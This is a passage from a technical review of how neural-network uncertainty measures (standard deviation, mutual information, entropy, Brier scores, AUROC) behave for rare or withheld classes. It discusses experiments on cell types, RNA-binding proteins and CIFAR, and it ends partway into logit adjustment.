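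However, grouping by true class can make even a perfectly calibrated network look overconfident on a rare class. Suppose 100 test pictures look alike, 90 of them show dogs and 10 show cats, and the network calls them all dogs with a confidence of 0.9. It is right 90% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated on these pictures. But on the ten cats alone, its confidence is 0.9 and its accuracy is 0. A gap between confidence and accuracy in a true-class group is therefore not evidence of miscalibration by itself. The experimenter should compare it with the gap for the same class in the full-data network.

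A different drawback of grouping by predicted class is that the result depends on the mix of classes in the test set. In the invented example, the precision of 0.97 comes from a test set with 1,000 pictures of the withheld class. With only 100, the network would recognise 60 and still wrongly assign 20 others to the class, for a precision of 0.75. With 50, precision would fall to 0.60, below the confidence of 0.70, and the class would change from underconfident to overconfident. The network is the same in all three cases, and the figures for the true-class group would not change. Prati and Johari prove more generally that, for a network whose behaviour within each class is unchanged, a measure stays the same when the class proportions change if and only if it depends only on the scores within each true class.

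The predicted-class group also shrinks as the retained fraction r falls. At 5% recall, the group contains about 50 correctly classified pictures, so a precision of 0.9 has a standard error of about four percentage points. At r = 0, the group is usually empty.

### What the different scores measure

The standard deviation of a class's probability measures how much that probability varies from one network to the next, so, like mutual information, it needs several networks. Confidence, entropy and mutual information each give one number per picture, so they can't show whether the uncertainty is between car and truck or between car and the withheld class.

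But the standard deviation has a flaw that matters for rare classes, because it must be small when a class's average probability over the networks is close to 0. If that average is m, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is at most m(1 − m). A probability is never above 1, so its square is never larger than the probability itself, and the average of the squares is at most m. The variance is the average of the squares minus m², so it is at most m − m² = m(1 − m).

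When m is 0.5, the variance can reach 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.5. When m is 0.01, their maximums are 0.0099 and 0.0995, reached only if one network in a hundred gives the class a probability of 1 and the rest give it 0. A lower class frequency reduces m, which forces the standard deviation down, and a user could read this as growing agreement among the networks about the rare class.

### A score that shows which class causes the uncertainty

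Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, derive a correction for this from the formula for mutual information. Entropy is a sum with one term for each class, −p ln p, and the curve of that term bends more sharply at small p (its second derivative is −1/p). For a curved function, the average over several values differs from the function at their average by approximately half the second derivative times the variance. The average of a class's term is therefore lower than the term at the average probability m by about

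variance / (2m)

The sum of these amounts over all the classes is approximately the mutual information. Toure and Stephens use each class's amount as its score. The score can be at most (1 − m)/2. For a very rare class, this limit approaches 0.5, whereas the limit on the variance approaches 0.

Suppose five networks give a rare class probabilities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.20. The average is 0.05 and the variance is 0.0056. The score is the variance divided by twice the average, so it is 0.0056 / 0.10 = 0.056. A common class with the same variance and an average of 0.5 would score 0.0056, a tenth as much.

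The approximation is poor in this example because one network differs so much from the others. The class's exact share of the mutual information is 0.042, so the score is a third too high. To flag such cases, Toure and Stephens divide the size of the third central moment (the average cubed distance from the mean) by 3 × m × variance, and treat values above 0.3 as a warning. The example gives 0.75. The warning is therefore likely when only one network recognises a rare class, which is one of the cases a user would most like to detect.

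They tested the score on photographs of the retina, where a network graded diabetic eye disease on a four-level scale. They pooled 39,970 photographs from three public collections and counted the two highest grades as serious because patients with them need treatment. The network was Bayesian, and they ran each photograph through it 30 times. They ranked the photographs by each uncertainty score so that the most uncertain could go to a doctor. Among the remaining photographs, they measured the miss rate, which is the share of serious cases that the network graded as not serious. The table gives the miss rate when 80% of the photographs remain, and the area under the curve of miss rate against the percentage remaining. Lower is better for both.

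| Score used for ranking | Area under the curve | Miss rate at 80% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Toure and Stephens's score, larger of the two serious grades | 0.285 | 0.302 |
| Mutual information | 0.436 | 0.339 |
| Entropy | 0.604 | 0.401 |
| Confidence | 0.639 | 0.439 |
| Variance, summed over the serious grades | 0.650 | 0.409 |

The variance of the serious grades did worst over the whole curve, probably because the average probability of the highest grade was only about 0.06, which limits how large its variance can be. The new score did best, but its advantage over mutual information was much smaller at 80%, where the network still missed three in ten of the serious cases it kept.

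The comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from measuring disagreement, because the new score, unlike mutual information, entropy and confidence, also takes into account that two particular grades matter most. Toure and Stephens compared ten rankings, but none used the average probability of the serious grades, which takes one line of code to compute and might have caught many of the same patients.

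The ranking of the scores also depended on how the repeated predictions were obtained. With MC dropout, the new score had an area of 0.419, hardly better than the 0.425 for mutual information. The best score, with an area of 0.197, was a different one by the same researchers. It is high only when the probabilities of a serious grade and a non-serious grade move in opposite directions from run to run. That score was also the best with a deep ensemble of five networks, at 0.223, but it did worse with the Bayesian network, at 0.416.

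Dividing by 2m does not fully remove the effect of class frequency either. Suppose two networks trained on the full data classify a hard picture of a cat, and one gives odds of 2 to 1 for cat while the other gives odds of 1 to 2. Lowering the frequency of cats in the training data multiplies both odds by r, as the odds formula predicts, so they still differ by a factor of four. The table shows how the scores change.

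| r | Probabilities of cat | Standard deviation | Score for cat (nats) | Mutual information (nats) | Standard deviation / average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 and 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.028 | 0.057 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.167 and 0.048 | 0.060 | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 and 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.60 |

The standard deviation, Toure and Stephens's score and mutual information all fall as the class becomes rarer, while the standard deviation as a fraction of the average rises. An experimenter could therefore report that the networks became more certain or less certain about cats, depending on the measure. At very small r, the variance falls in proportion to r² and Toure and Stephens's score in proportion to r, so the score falls more slowly but still approaches zero. Toure and Stephens found a similar effect in a network that predicted deaths in intensive care. When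 they tested it on newborns, the average probability of death was close to zero, and the variance shrank too fast for the division in their score to compensate.

### Average entropy as a measure of a class

Researchers can also average an uncertainty score over a class's training pictures, which requires no test pictures of the rare class. In *Class Uncertainty*, Baltaci, Oksuz and colleagues (2023) trained a deep ensemble, computed the entropy of its averaged prediction for every training picture, and took the mean for each class. They call this mean "class uncertainty" and proposed it as a replacement for class size in methods that compensate for imbalance.

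Their main test used a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 50, whose classes range from 500 training pictures to 10. They ranked the 100 classes by class uncertainty and by an ordinary network's error rate on the test set. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.92, where 1 means they are identical. Ranking the classes by size instead of uncertainty, smallest first, gave a correlation of 0.82 with the error ranking. Size was sometimes a poor guide to difficulty. For example, three classes with 323, 66 and 12 training pictures had very similar test errors.

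So the average entropy of a class is a good guide to how often the network gets that class wrong, at least on this dataset. But the correlation compares classes rather than individual pictures, and the network can still make confident errors in a class with a high average entropy. The result therefore does not show that a user could pick out the errors within a rare class.

Class uncertainty also depends on how difficult a class is, as well as how little data it has. Baltaci and colleagues built a 20-class dataset from the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and ten classes of photographed house-number digits, with the same number of images in every class. Class uncertainty was generally higher for the CIFAR-10 classes, which are harder. An easy class with data withheld might therefore still have a lower average entropy than a difficult class with full data. The useful comparison is again with the same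 class at r = 1.

Their plots normalise the values so that they add up to one across all classes. As they raised the imbalance ratio, the normalised value rose for small classes and fell for large ones. But the fall may come only from the normalisation. Suppose two classes start with an average entropy of 0.2 bits each, so each has a share of 0.5. If the small class's entropy rises to 0.6 and the large class's to 0.25, the large class's share falls to 0.29 although the network has become less certain about it. Experimenters should report the unnormalised averages.

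Averaging over test pictures also avoids a problem with training pictures, because a network that has memorised its training set gives nearly every training picture an entropy close to zero. Any remaining differences probably depend on when training stopped.

### Why 0.5 is the wrong reference point for a rare class

In a two-class problem, entropy and the upper limit m(1 − m) on the variance are both highest at a probability of 0.5. Many uncertainty scores therefore treat 0.5 as the point of greatest uncertainty. That makes sense if the classes are equally common, but not if one of them makes up 1% of the data.

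If a network has learned nothing useful about a picture, its best estimate of the probability of the rare class is the base rate, 0.01, which gives an entropy of only 0.08 bits. If the network gives another picture a probability of 0.5, the odds of the rare class have risen from 1:99 to 1:1. That picture gets the maximum entropy of 1 bit, even though the rise in odds reflects strong evidence for the rare class.

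Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Modeling for Multi-Objective RTA Interception with Distillation Acceleration*, ran into this problem at the Chinese online retailer JD.com. Their system decides which ad requests are worth passing on, and lets through the most uncertain ones in case they are valuable. Clicks are fairly common but purchases are very rare, and for purchases the uncertainty from repeated runs mostly tracked the predicted probability and added no information. A request with a predicted purchase probability near 0.5 counted as highly uncertain, although it was one of the most promising.

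They explain this with an approximate formula for the variance that remains when a network trains in small noisy steps:

variance = ηc / (2 − ηc × q(1 − q))

Here η is the learning rate, c measures how strongly the network's output for the picture responds to changes in the weights, and q is the true probability of the rare class. The variance is highest at q = 0.5, but only slightly unless ηc is large. At ηc = 0.1, it is about 1% higher at q = 0.5 than at q = 0. The limit m(1 − m) probably explains more of the link between uncertainty and predicted probability, and it applies however the network was trained.

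A better reference point is the class prior. Collell, Prelec and Patil (2016), in *Reviving Threshold-Moving*, divide each class's probability by its prior and choose the class with the largest result. With priors of 0.8 and 0.2 and probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the results are 0.875 and 1.5, so the rule chooses the rarer class. They prove that this rule gives the highest possible average recall over the classes, provided the probabilities are correct and the class proportions are the same in training and use. With two classes, the rule's choice changes exactly where a class's probability equals its prior.

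The same division can change an entropy score. After rescaling the results to sum to one, the experimenter can compute the entropy again:

| Probability of a class with a base rate of 1% | Entropy (bits) | Entropy after dividing by the priors (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

The adjustment swaps the entropies of the pictures with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5. The middle column gives the uncertainty about a picture's class if the rare class stays rare in use. The right-hand column gives it if both classes are equally common, which better matches a balanced test set. However, the adjusted score is more sensitive to errors because it depends on small probabilities. If a network gives 0.001 instead of 0.01, the probability changes by less than one percentage point, but the adjusted entropy drops from 1 bit to 0.44.

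### Calibration for each class

Averaging over the whole test set can also hide a badly calibrated class, as the earlier example with an expected calibration error of 0 showed. In *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data*, Wallace and Dahabreh (2012) found that a rare class's probabilities can be too low on its own examples even when overall calibration looks good. They regarded the problem as previously unexplored.

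Their way of exposing it was to compute the Brier score separately for each class. The Brier score for a class is the average squared difference between the probability of that class and the truth, which is 1 for items that belong to the class and 0 for items that do not. Lower is better. Prati and Johari write the overall score as a weighted mix of two parts:

overall score = π × (score on the class's own items) + (1 − π) × (score on all other items)

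where π is the share of test items that belong to the class. When π is 0.01, the class's own items contribute almost nothing. A network that gives every item a probability of 0.01 has an overall score of 0.0099, which looks excellent, but its score on the rare class's own items is 0.98, close to the worst possible value of 1.

The separate scores reveal that failure, and they do not change with the mix of classes in the test set. Prati and Johari describe the two parts as squared errors within each class, which depend on both calibration and how well the network separates the classes. The network in this example is perfectly calibrated, since 1% of the items do belong to the class, but it can't tell one item from another.

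A worse problem is that the score on the rare class's own items rewards exaggeration. Collell and colleagues point out that it would be a perfect zero if the network gave the class a probability of 1 every time. Suppose 100 test items look alike and 10 of them belong to the rare class, so that the honest probability is 0.1:

| Probability given to all 100 items | Score on the 10 rare items | Score on the other 90 | Average of the two | Overall score |
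|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (honest) | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Only the overall score is best when a network gives the correct probability. The average of the two class scores is best at 0.5, which would be correct if the classes were equally common. An experimenter who uses that average therefore rewards networks for the probabilities they would give under balanced data.

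On 36 two-class datasets, Collell and colleagues compared ensembles of decision trees trained on the natural class proportions with ensembles trained on rebalanced data. The rebalanced ensembles had significantly better Brier scores on the rare class, and plots of predicted probability against observed frequency showed that this was because they generally gave that class too high a probability. The ensembles trained on natural proportions were well calibrated on 21 of the 36 datasets. Differences in training proportions may explain some of the disagreement in the literature over whether classifiers give rare classes too little probability or too much.

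Collell and colleagues recommend such plots for this check. To make one for the withheld class, the experimenter sorts all test items, whatever their true class, into bins by the probability the network gives the withheld class. In each bin, the average probability should equal the share of items that belong to that class. This avoids both earlier groupings, because the bins do not depend on the true class or the network's final answer.

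The same bins allow a numerical split. For binned probabilities, the overall Brier score is

uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty is π(1 − π), resolution measures how much the share of the class varies from bin to bin, and reliability, which measures calibration, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual share. In the example with 100 similar items, uncertainty is 0.09 and resolution is 0 because all the items share one bin. Reliability is 0 for a stated probability of 0.1 (the actual share), 0.16 for 0.5 and 0.81 for 1.0, which gives the overall scores in the table.

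Even an ideal network would fail this check on a balanced test set after withholding, because its probabilities shift as the odds formula predicts. The experimenter can remove this effect by giving each test item of the withheld class a weight of r, and every other item a weight of 1, when computing the shares. An ideal network then passes, so any remaining gap comes from overfitting or other errors in the network's probabilities.

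## What uncertainty methods report about an underrepresented class

Saran and colleagues tested how making a class scarce in training affects the uncertainty reported by three methods: a Bayesian neural network, a deep ensemble of ten networks and a network with MC dropout. On each of two biological tasks, they trained each method once on balanced and once on imbalanced data, then tested both versions on the same balanced test set. They repeated this with five random seeds, each with a new split of the data into training, validation and test sets.

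The researchers measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of a class's probability over repeated predictions. The Bayesian network and MC dropout made 100 predictions for each item, and the ensemble made ten, one per network. The researchers compared the median score under balanced and imbalanced training on a log₂ scale, where +1 means the median doubled and −1 means it halved.

### A cell type with a fifth of its training data

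In one task, networks with two layers of ten units sorted bone marrow cells into four types. The imbalanced training set had 587 erythroblasts, which develop into red blood cells, instead of 2,673, and more cells of each of the other three types. The table gives the change in the median score among the cells that the networks assigned to each type, with the number of seeds in which the score rose in brackets.

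| Cell type | Training cells after imbalance (one seed) | Bayesian network | Ensemble | MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erythroblast | 587 | +5.6 (5 of 5) | +1.2 (5 of 5) | 0.0 (2 of 5) |
| Activated CD4+ T cell | 3,487 | +2.4 (4 of 5) | −0.8 (0 of 5) | 0.0 (3 of 5) |
| Natural killer cell | 4,515 | +1.1 (4 of 5) | −1.2 (0 of 5) | −0.5 (2 of 5) |
| CD14+ monocyte | 7,444 | −0.6 (2 of 5) | −3.8 (0 of 5) | −0.8 (0 of 5) |

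The Bayesian network's score for erythroblasts rose by a factor of 49 and the ensemble's by a factor of 2.3. Mutual information gave much the same result as the standard deviation, with rises of 5.1 and 1.8 units. Both methods' scores rose in every seed, as expected, but five seeds are too few for a sign test to reach the usual 5% significance level.

A large relative rise can still be small in absolute terms. With balanced training, the Bayesian network's median score over all test cells was below 0.001. If the median for erythroblasts started at 0.0001, a 49-fold rise would bring it to about 0.005. Only someone who had also trained the network on balanced data would notice such a change.

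MC dropout did not respond to the missing training data, probably because its uncertainty was already high for all cells. With balanced data, its median uncertainty score was between 0.14 and 0.22, although it classified about 99% of the cells correctly. With ten units per layer and a dropout rate of 0.3, each run switches off about three units per layer, which may disturb the output so much that missing training data make no visible difference. Saran and colleagues also tried a lower rate and dropout in the last layer only, but no setting consistently raised the score for erythroblasts.

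The ensemble was instead underconfident. With balanced data, it classified 99% of the cells correctly, but its average confidence was only 0.75. With imbalanced data, its accuracy fell to 96% and its average confidence rose to 0.77.

This task was too easy to show much about errors on a scarce class. The ensemble made the most mistakes, about 130 on the 3,600 test cells. About 900 of those cells were erythroblasts, so recall for that type would have been about 85% even if every mistake had been on an erythroblast.

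### The grouping changes the sign

Saran and colleagues also computed each type's median score over all test cells, not only those the networks assigned to it. The ensemble's score for erythroblasts then fell by 1.6 units in every seed instead of rising by 1.2. The Bayesian network's rise for erythroblasts shrank from 5.6 to 1.5 units, with a standard deviation of 2.4 between seeds. Its largest rise, 3.6 units, was now for activated T cells, which had gained training data.

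The ensemble's score probably falls more because the predicted probabilities are lower than because its members agree more closely. Three quarters of the test cells are not erythroblasts, and training on fewer erythroblasts brings these cells' predicted probability of being one closer to zero, which forces the standard deviation down.

Neither grouping isolates the cells that really are erythroblasts, which a withholding experiment needs.

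Saran and colleagues also tested, with balanced training data, how well each method's uncertainty scores identify errors. Among the 10% of test cells with the highest scores, the Bayesian network misclassified 11%, compared with 1.2% of all test cells. MC dropout misclassified 6%, compared with 1% overall, so its scores still ranked cells usefully even though they were high for all cells. The ensemble misclassified only 0.6%, compared with 1.1% overall. Of its most uncertain cells, 93% were activated T cells, so its score mainly identified a cell type.

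### When only the other classes grow

The other task was to predict which of three proteins binds to a stretch of RNA. The rarest protein, QKI, stayed at roughly 820 training sequences while the other two classes grew. The table again groups the test items by predicted class.

| Protein | Growth in training data | Bayesian network | MC dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QKI | None | +4.6 | +6.7 | −2.0 |
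| PUM2 | 2.8 times | +0.9 | +1.1 | −6.4 |
| MBNL1 | 10.2 times | −1.5 | −2.7 | −10.5 |

The Bayesian network and MC dropout became less certain about QKI in all five seeds, while the ensemble became more certain about every protein. Over all test sequences, the first two methods became less certain about every protein, but their uncertainty rose least for QKI, so the result again depends on how the test sequences are grouped.

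The networks had no fewer QKI sequences to learn from than before, so a lack of QKI data cannot explain the rise in the Bayesian network's uncertainty. QKI's lower frequency in the training set is a more likely cause. Saran and colleagues, however, describe the rise as the response expected of an epistemic score.

The odds formula gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose two networks give an erythroblast probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9995 for the correct type, with a standard deviation of 0.00025. In one seed, the odds of erythroblast against the most common cell type fell by a factor of 12.7. The same fall here would change the probabilities to 0.987 and 0.994 and the standard deviation to 0.0031. The score would rise by 3.6 units, although the ratio between the two networks' odds would be unchanged. Frequency alone could raise the score for erythroblasts by 2.6 to 3.7 units, depending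 on the main rival cell type, and the score for QKI by up to 3.3.

The formula could therefore explain about half or more of the Bayesian network's rise for erythroblasts, and it predicts a larger rise than the ensemble showed. This estimate is rough because real networks do not follow the formula exactly. But it means that a rise in the standard deviation for a class with reduced training data is weak evidence that the method has detected a lack of knowledge.

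The ensemble became more certain about QKI, contrary to the formula, so some other effect must have outweighed the change in frequency. One candidate is the size of the training set, which grew from about 2,600 sequences to 12,392. With batches of fixed size, each pass through the larger set also takes about five times as many training steps. Both changes tend to make networks more alike and more confident. On the whole test set, accuracy rose from 0.96 to 0.97, only about half as much as average confidence, which rose from 0.96 to 0.98. The gap between confidence and accuracy could be larger for QKI.

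### Twenty-seven proteins of different sizes

Saran and colleagues also trained a Bayesian network on 27 proteins with naturally unequal amounts of data, from 148 to 7,354 sequences each. Among the sequences assigned to each protein, the median score was 0 for the largest class and 0.22 for the smallest. The rank correlation between class size and median score was −0.59, and the median for the five smallest classes was 57 times that for the five largest.

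Scarcity probably explains only part of the small classes' high uncertainty scores. The network confused proteins from the same complex or family three times as often as expected from how often it predicted each protein. Three of the five smallest classes are parts of one complex, eIF3, and bind many of the same RNA molecules. A sequence that binds one part may well bind the others, but the data give each sequence only one correct label. Some of the uncertainty may therefore be aleatoric, and more sequences would not reduce it.

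### MC dropout on CIFAR-10

In an earlier paper, *Striking the Right Balance with Uncertainty* (2019), Khan, Hayat and colleagues found that MC dropout gave higher uncertainty for classes with fewer training pictures. They removed 90% of the training pictures from half of the CIFAR-10 classes. A network already trained on ImageNet converted each picture to features, and a smaller network with two layers of 512 units and dropout classified the picture from those features. They ran the smaller network ten times per picture and used the variance of its outputs as the uncertainty. The paper shows the uncertainty values only in a chart.

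The larger layers may explain why dropout responded here but not in the cell task, because switching off a share of 512 units disturbs the output much less than switching off three of ten. However, the chart compares thinned classes with complete ones in the same dataset, not with the same classes before thinning. If the thinned half contained difficult classes such as cat and dog, part of the difference would have existed even with full data.

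Khan and colleagues then used the uncertainty estimates in training, requiring a wider margin around more uncertain classes. Accuracy on the imbalanced CIFAR-10 rose from 76.8% with ordinary training to 80.6%. Much of that gain probably came from the wider margins themselves, because adding the uncertainty estimates to four existing margin methods improved accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points.

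### When every class is equally scarce

Removing the same fraction of examples from every class keeps the class frequencies equal, so any change must come from having fewer examples. Valdenegro-Toro (2021, *Exploring the Limits of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Low-Shot Settings*) trained networks on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with between 1 and 5,000 images per class. The paper compares an ordinary network and six uncertainty methods, including deep ensembles, MC dropout and a network with a Bayesian last layer, using five trials at each size.

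Every method became more confident as the training set grew, as expected. But DUQ, which classifies a picture by its distance from a learned centre for each class, had its highest entropy at about 50 pictures per class, not at the smallest training set sizes.

The probabilities were unreliable despite the lower confidence. With few pictures per class, nearly all the methods were well calibrated on their training pictures but poorly calibrated on the test pictures. Test calibration improved with more data. The networks fitted their training pictures well, so they were probably overconfident on the test pictures.

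Part of the trend may come from the length of training. Valdenegro-Toro trained every network for 100 passes over its training data in batches of 64. That is 100 steps with one picture per class and about 78,000 steps with 5,000 per class, so the networks with more data also had far more steps in which to become confident.

Fellaji and Pennerath also reduced the training data for all classes together, but measured mutual information instead. It fell once fewer than about 1,000 CIFAR-10 images were left, an average of 100 per class. Both results can be true, because networks that are uncertain in much the same way have low confidence but hardly disagree.

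Fellaji and Pennerath then varied both network size and the amount of training data, using fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In theory, a larger network has more ways to fit the same data, so epistemic uncertainty should rise with size. On MNIST it fell as the networks grew, both for ensembles and for MC dropout. On CIFAR-10 it was low for large networks trained on little data, where theory predicts a peak. Accuracy did not collapse there, and for a given training set the larger networks were somewhat more accurate. Mutual information may therefore be a poor indicator of scarce data in a large modern network, although shrinking a whole dataset is a different test from removing examples from one class.

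The table shows the direction of change as a class or the whole dataset gets smaller. For Saran and colleagues, items are grouped by predicted class unless otherwise noted.

| Study | Design | Method | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimone and colleagues | One class thinned | Coin-flip sampling | Vote entropy up |
| Saran and colleagues, cells | One class thinned, others enlarged | Bayesian network | Up |
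| | | Ensemble | Up, but down over all test cells |
| | | MC dropout | No change |
| Saran and colleagues, proteins | One class unchanged, others enlarged | Bayesian network | Up |
| | | MC dropout | Up |
| | | Ensemble | Down |
| Khan and colleagues | Half of the classes thinned | MC dropout | Higher than in the complete classes |
| Valdenegro-Toro | All classes thinned equally | Ordinary network and six methods | Confidence down |
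| Fellaji and Pennerath | All classes thinned together | Ensemble | Mutual information up, then down below about 1,000 pictures |

### How ensemble members can agree on a wrong answer

The ensemble's results are the least consistent in the table, although ensembles usually perform best on the general benchmarks that Gillis and Trappenberg cite. When a single class is scarce, several factors can lead the ensemble's members to make the same mistake.

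The members of an ensemble start from different weights but train on the same few examples. If an experimenter keeps 100 pictures of cats and most happen to show tabbies, all ten networks will learn that cats have stripes and may misclassify a black cat. The members also share the same class frequencies, so the odds formula moves every member's prediction away from the scarce class by the same amount.

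*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) discusses an argument by Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, who split epistemic uncertainty into bias and variance. The bias is the distance between the average prediction and the true probability, and the variance is the spread of the predictions around their average. Disagreement between networks measures only the variance. Measuring the bias requires the true probability, which nobody knows for real data.

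Suppose the true probability that a picture shows a cat is 0.9, and five networks estimate it as 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15. Their average is 0.10 and their variance is 0.0012. The squared bias is 0.8², or 0.64, so the disagreement between the networks accounts for less than 1% of their mean squared error. Withholding data can increase the bias while the variance stays small.

An ordinary ensemble also misses part of the variance, because its members all train on the same data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes how to measure this part separately. The experimenter trains one ensemble on the full dataset, then draws several resampled copies and trains an ensemble on each. Networks trained on the same copy disagree because of random starts and training order, while ensembles trained on different copies disagree because of the choice of examples. With ten networks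 per ensemble and ten copies, this requires training 110 networks.

In a withholding experiment, each network could be trained on a different 100 of the 5,000 cat pictures. If these networks disagreed much more than the members of one ensemble, the ensemble's score would understate how much the answer depends on which cats remained. But cats would be equally rare in every training set, so the comparison would still miss any error caused by that rarity. When a class is rare in reality, researchers have only the 100 pictures and can only resample those.

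### Removing the class completely

Researchers treat complete removal (r = 0) as a case of out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs unlike the training data. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) applies it to brain-computer interfaces that recognise imagined movements. In its leave-one-class-out test, a model trains on all classes except one and is then tested on every class.

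The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a random item from the missing class gets a higher uncertainty score than a random item from a familiar class. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5.

Recent comparisons disagree about which uncertainty score best detects unfamiliar inputs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and found that mutual information separated unfamiliar pictures most reliably, though it warns that this can depend on the kind of shift and how the test is set up. *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification through Information Growth* (2026) left several classes out of datasets whose items are linked in a network, and found that the best choice among total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty varied with the model and with how the test made items unfamiliar.

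*probly* (2026) compared many uncertainty methods using a network trained on ImageNet, and tested them on unfamiliar pictures, some similar to ImageNet and some very different. Evidential models, which train one network to output its own uncertainty directly, were among the worst. Hoarau also reviews criticism of these models and says the general conclusion is that they are unsuitable for measuring epistemic uncertainty.

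Two studies give detection rates for data from an entirely different source:

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Method and score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human RNA (Saran and colleagues) | Coronavirus RNA | MC dropout, standard deviation | 0.89 |
| | | Bayesian network, standard deviation | 0.87 |
| | | Ensemble, standard deviation | 0.84 |
| Clothing (Toure and Stephens) | Handwritten Japanese characters | Bayesian network, mutual information | 0.72 |
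| | | Bayesian network, confidence | 0.67 |
| Intensive-care patients (Toure and Stephens) | Newborns | Bayesian network, mutual information | 0.80 |
| | | Bayesian network, confidence | 0.69 |

A method with an AUROC of 0.87 can still miss most of an unknown class when false alarms are kept low. Saran and colleagues also measured how much viral RNA each method caught when its threshold was set to falsely flag 5% of human sequences. The Bayesian network caught 34%, MC dropout 40% and the ensemble 26%. If 100 of 1,000 items belonged to an unknown class, a method with the Bayesian network's rates would flag 34 of them, along with 45 of the 900 familiar items.

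A withheld class will often be harder to detect than these examples because it comes from the same source as the familiar classes. A picture of a cat has the same size, style and background as a picture of a dog, while a Japanese character looks nothing like a shirt. The odds formula also implies this difficulty, because when a class with one close lookalike is withheld, even an ideal network gives nearly all the probability to the lookalike, and the entropy of its prediction is close to zero.

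The amount of data for the remaining classes also matters. Valdenegro-Toro found that all the uncertainty methods got better at separating test pictures from foreign ones as the training set grew. Fellaji and Pennerath found that the AUROC fell below 0.5 for large networks trained on few CIFAR-10 pictures when the foreign pictures showed house numbers. Mutual information tended to be lower for the house numbers than for pictures of the classes the networks had trained on, so flagging low scores would have detected the house numbers better than flagging high ones.

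### Networks that start from pretrained features

Many people now build a classifier by adding a small classifying layer to a large pretrained network. The uncertainty estimate then usually covers only the added layer. Toure and Stephens tested how this affects the separation of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They replaced between 10% and 50% of the training labels at random, which should raise aleatoric uncertainty and leave epistemic uncertainty almost unchanged. They divided the percentage change in the epistemic score by the percentage change in the aleatoric score. A ratio of 0 means the two are fully separate, and a ratio of 1 means they change by the same percentage.

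For a small Bayesian network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the ratio of the percentage change in mutual information to the percentage change in aleatoric uncertainty stayed below 0.05 at every noise level. For a frozen pretrained network with a Bayesian classifier, the ratio was between 0.74 and 1.97. With 10% of the labels replaced, a 1% change in the pretrained network's aleatoric uncertainty came with a change of more than 1.8% in its mutual information.

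Toure and Stephens attribute the difference to pretraining, because the frozen features were not trained to give meaningful variation between predictions. The two networks also had different designs, so the test does not fully isolate the effect of pretraining. Toure and Stephens add that de Jong and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2026 with ensembles, finding that pretrained members separated the two kinds of uncertainty less well than members trained from scratch.

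This matters for a class with some of its training images removed, even though the test used wrong labels rather than missing images. Lowering a class's frequency can by itself raise aleatoric uncertainty, because it can move a confident prediction closer to an even split. In a pretrained network, mutual information may rise too, and an experimenter could mistake that rise for a sign that the network lacks data.

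Fixed features also limit what the networks can be uncertain about. In the cell task, Saran and colleagues used a separate model to reduce each cell's gene activity to 20 numbers, and did not recompute them after removing some of the erythroblasts. They point out that a classifier can be uncertain only about differences between cells that these numbers preserve. Khan and colleagues likewise took their features from a network trained on ImageNet, which contains many pictures of cats, dogs and trucks. Both experiments therefore show the effect of having few examples of a class when training the final classifier, but not when training the whole network or fine-tuning all the layers of a pretrained vision or language model.

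An experimenter who has to use a pretrained network can first run the label test, which replaces 10% of the labels in the full dataset. If this raises mutual information and average entropy by about the same percentage, a later rise in mutual information for a withheld class is not evidence of missing knowledge.

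## Correcting the probabilities of an underrepresented class

When a network is confidently wrong about a rare class, a user can try to correct its probabilities. Predictions for the class are worse both because it is less frequent than the others and because it has few examples, but most remedies correct only for the frequency.

### Collecting more examples

New examples can address both causes if they raise the class's share of the training set. If a user adds 450 cat pictures to a CIFAR-10 training set that has only 50 left (r = 0.01), r rises to 0.1. By the odds formula, the probability for the typical cat photo then rises from 0.497 to 0.908, and the network has ten times as many cats to learn from. If the user instead labels new pictures as they arrive, in the same mix as the training set, only about one in 900 shows a cat. Finding 450 more would take about 405,000 labels, and cats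 would be as rare in the larger training set as before.

The benefit of extra data also depends on the model. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, simulated medical records with 8 or 16 measurements per patient and trained six kinds of model to predict an event. With 8 measurements and an event rate of 2%, the training sets contained about 18, 36 or 72 events. Models trained on the larger sets ranked patients only slightly better, and their calibration was unchanged. Image networks gain far more from extra data, as the rise in tumour recall with more training scans showed.

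### Dividing out the training frequencies

If no more examples are available, the user can undo the effect of frequency after training. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, applied this old idea to deep networks. For each class, they subtract the logarithm of its share of the training data, π, from the logit:

corrected logit = logit − τ × ln π

The strength τ is 1 in the basic version. The table shows the calculation for the typical cat photo. Withholding training data had lowered that photo's probability from 0.99 to 0.497.

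| | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 50 | 5,000 |
| Share of the training data, π | 0.00111 | 0.111 |
| Logit | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Probability | 0.497 | 0.503 |
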